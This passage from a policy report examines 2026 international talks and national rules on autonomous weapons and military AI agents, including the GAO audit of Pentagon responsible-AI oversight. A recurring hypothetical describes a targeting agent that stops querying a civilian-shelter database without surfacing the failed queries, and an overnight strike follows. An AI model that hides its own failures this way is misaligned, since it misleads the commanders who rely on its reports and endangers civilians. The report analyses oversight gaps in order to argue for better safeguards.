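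The chair confirmed, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed, that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for. Suppose an agent is connected to a loitering munition, and standing orders require an officer to approve each target. If the agent could send the coordinates without approval, the two together can attack without the officer and are, on a literal reading, an autonomous weapon. They are not an autonomous weapon if code outside the agent blocks the message until the officer approves. The definition would thus favour forces that enforce approval in software over those that only write it into orders. An agent not connected to any weapon, such as one that prints a list, probably falls outside the definition.

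### Human judgement and control, before and after the last day

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked governments to keep that requirement and its detailed measures. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also called it essential to keep a paragraph requiring these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

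IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards on the final day, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cites the same story and adds that the deletions included the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a reference to ethical considerations. The two governments each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

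The newspaper relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen. Austria's delegate had publicly described something similar earlier in September, the week after the experts adopted their report. The delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, but did not name anyone. The remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

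Of the deleted provisions, the review of AI-selected targets would have mattered most for agents, because it covered cases like that of the officer with 43 targets and 20 minutes. One argument for deleting it is that, read strictly, it could have required a person to examine each incoming missile before a ship's defences fired. Another is that the law already obliges attackers to take feasible precautions. An exception for missile defence would have met the first objection while keeping the rule. Some of the ideas the United States was removing from the UN text also resemble parts of its own 2023 directive, which it was then revising.

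The word order also changed. Delegates who described the final text spoke of "control and human judgment". In the older phrase, "human" can describe both nouns, but in the new one it describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that software may provide the control. The change may be only a drafting compromise, since the chair said the text still specifies how both control and judgment are to work. He also said the text still requires that the use and expected effects of these weapons be understandable in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker than predictability, because an engineer may understand that an agent's output varies between runs without being able to predict each output.

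### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC's working paper also proposed two additions to the experts' July draft report. One would have banned autonomous weapons that a person's presence triggers or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

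The other addition, which an earlier draft had included, would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its normal route. A weapon that learned to treat the bus as a target that day may still attack it the next, whereas a warship does not become a civilian object so quickly. The limit would also have kept an autonomous weapon from attacking the warehouse in the overnight example, which was at most a military object by use.

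On 3 December, the ICRC renewed its call for the first ban, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Even this ban would not cover a system such as Lavender as the Israeli military describes it, because a person approves each strike on a named individual.

### Who wanted a treaty

By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed starting negotiations in November.

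Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose what form it takes, and that these weapons could reduce the harm war does. The United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and had sought flexibility on human judgment even in a non-binding text, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. Turkey stated for the record that the experts' work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument.

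Britain's and China's positions were harder to classify. Britain "warmly" welcomed the September text and wanted a new mandate that would command broad support, but did not ask for a treaty. China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to everyone. Either position could lead to a treaty or to more discussion, and a government that expects Russia to refuse can take it without giving anything up.

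### The November review conference

The conference that was supposed to decide the next step opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights, in which Russia held up the proceedings, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then grew weaker in stages. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

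| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
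| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" throughout, and some delegates heard that its team had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The final decision gives governments until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others would view it less favorably, according to the Associated Press.

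The outcome is closer to the Russian and American position than to the majority's. Governments now have an agreed description of the weapons and a deadline, both of which they lacked three years earlier. But no state took on a new duty, and any party can still veto a binding text in 2028.

A majority of the convention's parties can call a conference on a new protocol, though adopting the protocol would in practice still take consensus. Supporters of a treaty could instead turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and in December 2024 passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3. Governments could also write a treaty outside the UN system, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

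Critics of that route say it would mainly bind the states that pose the least danger. The landmine treaty provides evidence for both sides. It led most countries to give up landmines even though Russia, China and the United States kept them, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure sooner, because armies in Ukraine already depend on drones.

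### The 2026 summit on responsible military AI

At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), no government can veto a text, because each government decides only whether to sign it. The summits cover all military AI, so their texts apply to agents that recommend targets.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, Reuters reported. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

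About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul in 2024. The American withdrawal weakens the process more than the fall in the number of endorsing countries does, because US forces have the best-documented use of AI in targeting and their allies often use the same software. The declaration is not binding, and its principles are so general that a signatory could field the overnight agent without openly breaking any of them.

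### The rules compared

In the table, "commanders" means that the power to stop a system comes from ordinary rank and not from a rule about AI.

| State or body | Binding rule or principle | Does it reach agents? | Named authority to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding policy for weapons; principles for other AI | The weapons policy reaches only agents that are part of a weapon; the principles reach all | Operators, for supervised weapons; otherwise commanders |
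| United Kingdom | Policy that binds the ministry's staff | Yes, through its general scope | Commanders; senior officers oversee compliance |
| NATO | Principles | Yes, as AI in general | None; systems must allow deactivation |
| France | Political commitment and an ethics committee's advice | Only as part of a weapon | Commanders |
| Australia | Described system of control; cyber advice on agents | Yes, by name in the cyber advice | Commanders |
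| India | Evaluation framework | Yes, as AI in general | None identified in public |
| China | Diplomatic position | Only as part of a weapon | None identified in public; a weapon that nobody can stop may be "unacceptable" |

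## Why coherent frameworks are missing

Nearly every large armed force has principles, policies and legal duties that apply to AI in some way, but critics of military AI often claim that most defence departments have no coherent framework for it. For example, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) call the existing norms "contested and incomplete" in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*. Whether the critics' claim is true depends on what a coherent framework has to contain.

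### What coherence requires

A coherent framework gives the same answers to six questions for both weapons and software: which systems it covers, what each may do without being asked, who can authorise and stop it, how people and machines divide the work, what evidence a force needs, and who is accountable for failures.

The answers can differ between systems if the framework gives a reason. For example, a missile battery may fire on a standing authorisation while a list of target buildings needs an officer's approval, because the battery must react faster. The answers can also be spread over several documents. The framework is incoherent if two documents give conflicting instructions about one system, or if moving a function from a weapon into separate software removes the system's safeguards.

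The table marks the American and British rules against this test.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are covered? | Partly: detailed rules for weapons, general ones for other AI | Yes: one policy for all AI |
| What may each do unasked? | Partly: weapons have limits of time and area, but software has no common limits | Partly: each project sets its own |
| Who can authorise and stop it? | Partly: named officials approve some weapons, but no named official has to approve a targeting agent | Partly: riskier projects need more senior approval, but stopping an agent is left to ordinary command |
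| How is work divided? | No: "appropriate" judgment, with no limit on workload | No: "context-appropriate" involvement, with no limit on workload |
| What evidence is needed? | Partly: realistic tests for weapons, unspecified tests for software | Mostly: evidence throughout a system's life, but the method of grading risk is not public |
| Who answers for failure? | Partly: staff remain responsible, but the rules don't divide responsibility among commander, tester and buyer | Mostly: each project has to state who is responsible |

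Neither Britain nor the United States has a coherent framework, though Britain comes closer. The British rules mainly have gaps, while the American rules also conflict with each other. The Pentagon's ethical principles require staff to understand a system's methods and test it throughout its life. The January strategy from the Department of War (2026) requires its AI office to arrange for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. An officer in charge of a planning agent can follow both the principles and the strategy only if her staff can understand and test a new model in a month.

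The strategy does include a way to settle such conflicts, since the AI office must bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. That could make the rules more coherent by weakening them, so a good framework needs more than coherence.

### The 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides the best evidence on how the American rules work in practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 reported AI uses across the Pentagon as of February. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

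Officials described the department's approach to responsible AI as "federated". The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out with their own staff and money. This can work if these organizations share what they learn, which has been the job of the Responsible AI Working Council since May 2021.

The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the audit, reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan for responsible AI, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others' practices while building its own oversight structure. The council still has no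 charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

The division that supports the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, the department had completed 35 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan, or 55 per cent. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's goals of 76 per cent by the end of fiscal year 2025 and 84 per cent a year later. To meet the second goal, the department would have had to complete 19 more lines in about five months, after taking nearly four years to complete the first 35. The AI office was also counting finished tasks without measuring whether they made any system more trustworthy.

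GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the services except the Coast Guard, and asked each about one use of AI. The ten uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

| Answer | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
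| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the department's responsible-AI tenets | 4 |

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) emphasizes the six officials who had identified risks. The four who had not are arguably more worrying, since oversight is partly meant to find risks and it is hard to think of a military use of AI that has none. However, some projects were at an early stage, which may explain several of the weaker answers. The three "don't know" answers matter especially for agents. In the overnight example, someone monitoring the agent after deployment might have noticed that it had stopped querying the shelter database.

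GAO cautions that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if it had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil and Agent Network launched. The council was not meeting for almost all of that time, so the results may reflect a low point for the department.

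GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, NPR reports. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that people building AI at the Pentagon took the responsible-AI tenets seriously, but that the tenets came from a memo rather than a formal instruction.

### Late policies and fewer testers

The problems are older than the current push for speed. The DoD Inspector General (2024) found that the AI office had been working for more than two years without a directive defining its powers. The deputy secretary of defense had ordered one by 1 June 2022, but in June 2024 it was still a draft, as was a more detailed instruction on AI policy. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of people to publish policy. Staff in the AI office and the chief information officer's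 office said the lack of policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what.

The department has since finished a plan for carrying out its 2023 AI strategy and given it to the inspector general. The directive now exists too, since GAO's audit cites it as a source of the AI office's powers.

Independent testing has become weaker. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of posts was back up to 45 by September. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. That still left almost four programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before.

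GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked expertise in the programmes assigned to them. The reorganisation abolished directorates, including one for emerging technologies, although the office also gained new units for cyber and space. GAO identified a greater risk of undetected faults but no case of one reaching troops. The office oversees weapon programmes, so many agents, such as one that drafts convoy orders, would not have come before it anyway.

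### Unclear terms and separate rules

Confusion over terms is the most common explanation for the lack of a framework. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for common terms across services, agencies and countries. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* reports that the Pentagon's 2022 plan named standard definitions as a foundation. Two years later, the inspector general was still waiting for policy that contained the basic terminology. CSIS points out that vendors can exploit the confusion by selling simple automation as an "agent" or by calling a powerful agent an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny.

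Clear definitions have not produced coherent frameworks. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons fairly carefully but doesn't cover an agent that finds the targets. Britain declined to define autonomous weapons, yet its policy covers more systems than the directive does. Vague terms are a serious problem for a buyer comparing two products, but they don't prevent a department from writing one policy for everything that uses AI.

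Another reason coherent frameworks are missing is that rules for weapons are separate from rules for software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many kinds of operation, not autonomy itself. American rules still reflect the older concern about autonomy. They require senior review for certain weapons, while a different office issues general guidance for other AI.

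There are good reasons to treat a missile and a payroll assistant differently, and Britain's single policy still includes little about workload or who stops an agent overnight. Pointing to the separate rules also partly describes the problem rather than explaining it. A fuller explanation would show why the Pentagon has not joined its two sets of rules, even though it has known for years that software influences targeting.

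### Speed as the overriding goal

One reason may be that the department's leaders have other priorities. The January strategy states that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law, which, read literally, include most of the department's guidance on AI. The AI office must track how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but the strategy doesn't require a separate count of errors.

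Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth saying that barriers including testing "are now treated as operational risks". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy, covering warships and Marine units, makes the same trade-off. The strategy also includes plans for an "AI War Council" that would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

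The emphasis on speed is unlikely to be the original cause of these faults, given when they began. The AI office's directive was already two years late in mid-2024, and the council stopped meeting before the present administration took office in January 2025. The emphasis on speed better explains why the department has been slow to repair the faults since then.

Speed is also a legitimate military aim. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano report Under Secretary Emil Michael's view that the Pentagon has used too little AI. An army that spends three years approving a tool for spotting missile launchers may lose soldiers to launchers the tool would have found. The Pentagon originally presented responsible AI as a way to go faster, on the theory that troops adopt tools they trust. If that theory is right, cutting tests could eventually slow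 adoption, but nobody has published figures that would show whether it is.

### Staff, reorganisation and test methods

The department is short of people who can do this work. It shed about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025 (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*). According to GAO, an earlier recommendation that the department set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

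The seven vacancies are better evidence of low priority than of a labour shortage. Filling them would cost very little for an organisation of three million people, and the department could do it if it wanted to. The January strategy orders the use of special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI talent. Even so, filling the posts would not be enough, because ten people could not review 378 uses of AI in any depth. The services would still do most of the checking.

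Repeated reorganisation has probably done as much damage as the vacancies. The Pentagon set up an AI centre in 2018, merged it with three other offices in 2022, moved the merged office under the under secretary for research in August 2025 and renamed it in November 2026. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, defends the 2025 move, saying it lets the office concentrate on delivering AI and working with the people who need it. The move may well help delivery, but officials gave the same restructuring as their reason for not expecting to fill the responsible-AI posts.

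The lack of accepted test methods is a harder obstacle, because money alone can't remove it. Nobody can reliably predict how an agent will behave in every situation it may meet. CDAO's *Statement on DoD 2024* lists free testing software, test frameworks and guidance on the risks of generative AI, but none of this amounts to a proven method for testing agents. Testers can still run simple checks, such as disconnecting a database to see whether the agent reports it. The other five questions depend little on testing, since a department can, for example, name the officer who stops an agent without knowing how often the agent fails.

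### Vendors and secrecy

Commercial suppliers built most of the models that military agents use, and they reveal only part of how the models work. The Air Force told GAO that proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Better contracts would help, but the Defense Department has been slow to learn how to write them. In a separate GAO review of AI purchases, defense officials said they were not prepared to collect lessons learned because their policies did not require it. Those lessons could have included contract terms on testing and data rights. In May 2025 the department was still planning how to identify its best practices for buying AI, according to GAO.

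Suppliers may influence the rules as well as the products. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines the risk that companies will shape international policy on military AI to suit themselves, and how governments could draw on their expertise while preventing this. The dispute with Anthropic doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the supplier wanted tighter limits than the Pentagon did. It also showed that the Pentagon can replace a supplier within months. Dependence on vendors restricts what testers can learn about a model, but the army still decides which databases an agent may read, whether it can send orders and who can shut it down.

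Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about military AI. GAO notes that the Pentagon is exempt from the requirement that federal agencies submit inventories of their AI uses. Secrecy can also cause problems inside a department. The Marine Corps told GAO that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, where staff would plan real strikes. But secrecy is a weak explanation for missing rules, because secret systems can have strict ones, as nuclear weapons do. Some departments may also have better frameworks than they publish, which is a strong reason to be cautious about claiming that rules are missing.

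Of these causes, the evidence best supports a combination of divided authority and low priority. The council has no charter, the tenets are in a memo, and the AI office spent its first two years without a directive. These problems are easy to solve, and none depends on a breakthrough in testing or a supplier's cooperation.

### The case that armed forces already have a framework

Defenders of the present arrangements can answer all six questions without a new document. The law of armed conflict covers every attack, whatever software helped to plan it. Rules of engagement set out what a force may do without asking permission. The chain of command determines who can authorise an operation and stop it. Commanders already divide work among their staff and judge how much evidence they need before an attack. Military courts and inquiries deal with failure. On this view, a separate framework for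 AI could do harm, because officers might start to see an agent's mistakes as the AI office's responsibility instead of their own.

Armed forces have absorbed radar, guided missiles and computers in this way. Each changed what commanders could know and how fast they had to act, but not their basic duties. In the overnight example, the commander already had a duty to take feasible precautions before striking the warehouse. She could have used her ordinary authority to require two independent sources for any new target, which might have saved the people inside.

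Detailed rules also go out of date quickly, and the Pentagon's record is the best evidence. If its AI office had also finished a detailed AI policy by June 2022, when its directive was due, the policy would have appeared about six months before ChatGPT and would probably have offered no useful guidance on language-model agents. A department that takes two years to approve a document can't regulate software that changes every few months, whereas commanders can rewrite an order overnight. Every extra approval also takes time, and a cautious force may suffer more casualties than one that accepts some mistakes.

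This view is right that no AI policy should replace the commander's responsibility, and that a long manual of technical requirements would probably soon be obsolete. But legal duties don't give people the means to fulfil them. The commander can take only the precautions her systems allow, and the agent's screen did not show the failed queries. She could have ordered two sources only if she had known that one was unreliable. A brigade commander is in no position at ten in the evening to require that agents report such failures, so somebody has to require it before an army buys them.

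Traditional command is based on the assumption that people exercise authority through separate decisions at identifiable moments. Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense (2026) that this assumption can fail when machines act quickly and in large numbers. An agent that adds, drops and reorders targets all night may make hundreds of small choices before an officer approves one. The chain of command identifies who was in charge that night, but not which choices needed human involvement.

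There is another gap in coalitions. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together but has not agreed on the authority under which they act. If two allies share a system and one requires more human approval than the other, it is unclear whose requirement applies. National commanders can settle this by talking when they have an hour, but not when the system proposes a strike faster than anyone can review it. Oktenli proposes a new and fairly modest rule under which, before allies field a shared system, each country would declare its approval threshold in a form that software can read.

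The argument that rules become outdated applies much more to some rules than to others. A requirement to test a named model becomes useless when the supplier replaces that model, but requirements to log failed queries or to name the officer who can stop an agent still apply. The core definition in the American weapons directive dates from 2012 and still works for weapons with AI that its drafters could not have examined.

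### How far the American evidence reaches

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from the United States, because its auditors question the defence department and publish the answers. The previous section compared only seven states and alliances, chosen partly because they have published something. None has a public framework that answers all six questions. This is consistent with the claim about most defence departments but falls well short of proving it.

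Some of the causes should apply almost everywhere. Testing an agent is no easier in Poland or South Korea than in the United States, and many armies buy from the same few suppliers. NATO has its own version of Maven, so its headquarters faces some of the same questions as the American military. Poorer defence departments may well struggle too, since even the Pentagon, with its money, staff and experience, can't keep a coordinating council going.

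Other causes are more specific to the United States. Particular leaders chose to make the cuts of 2025 and to adopt the doctrine that speed wins. The Pentagon is also unusually large, and 44 of its organisations sent people to a single working group on AI strategy. A small defence ministry might agree on one policy quickly but have nobody who could test an agent. It might also have few agents to govern, so the lack of a framework would matter less for now.

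British policy avoids the American split between weapons and software, so that split is not inevitable. Even so, British critics raise familiar concerns. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) points to secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue that the government is pursuing military AI with too few limits. These outside critics' arguments carry less weight than an audit with access to officials would.

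A fairly cheap survey could test the claim about most countries. Researchers could describe the overnight agent to the 35 governments that signed the 2026 declaration on military AI and ask each one the six questions about it. Officials could answer in general terms without revealing any classified system. Those governments have already endorsed clear chains of command and testing, so they are probably better prepared than average. If most of them could not name the person who would stop the agent, the claim would be much stronger.
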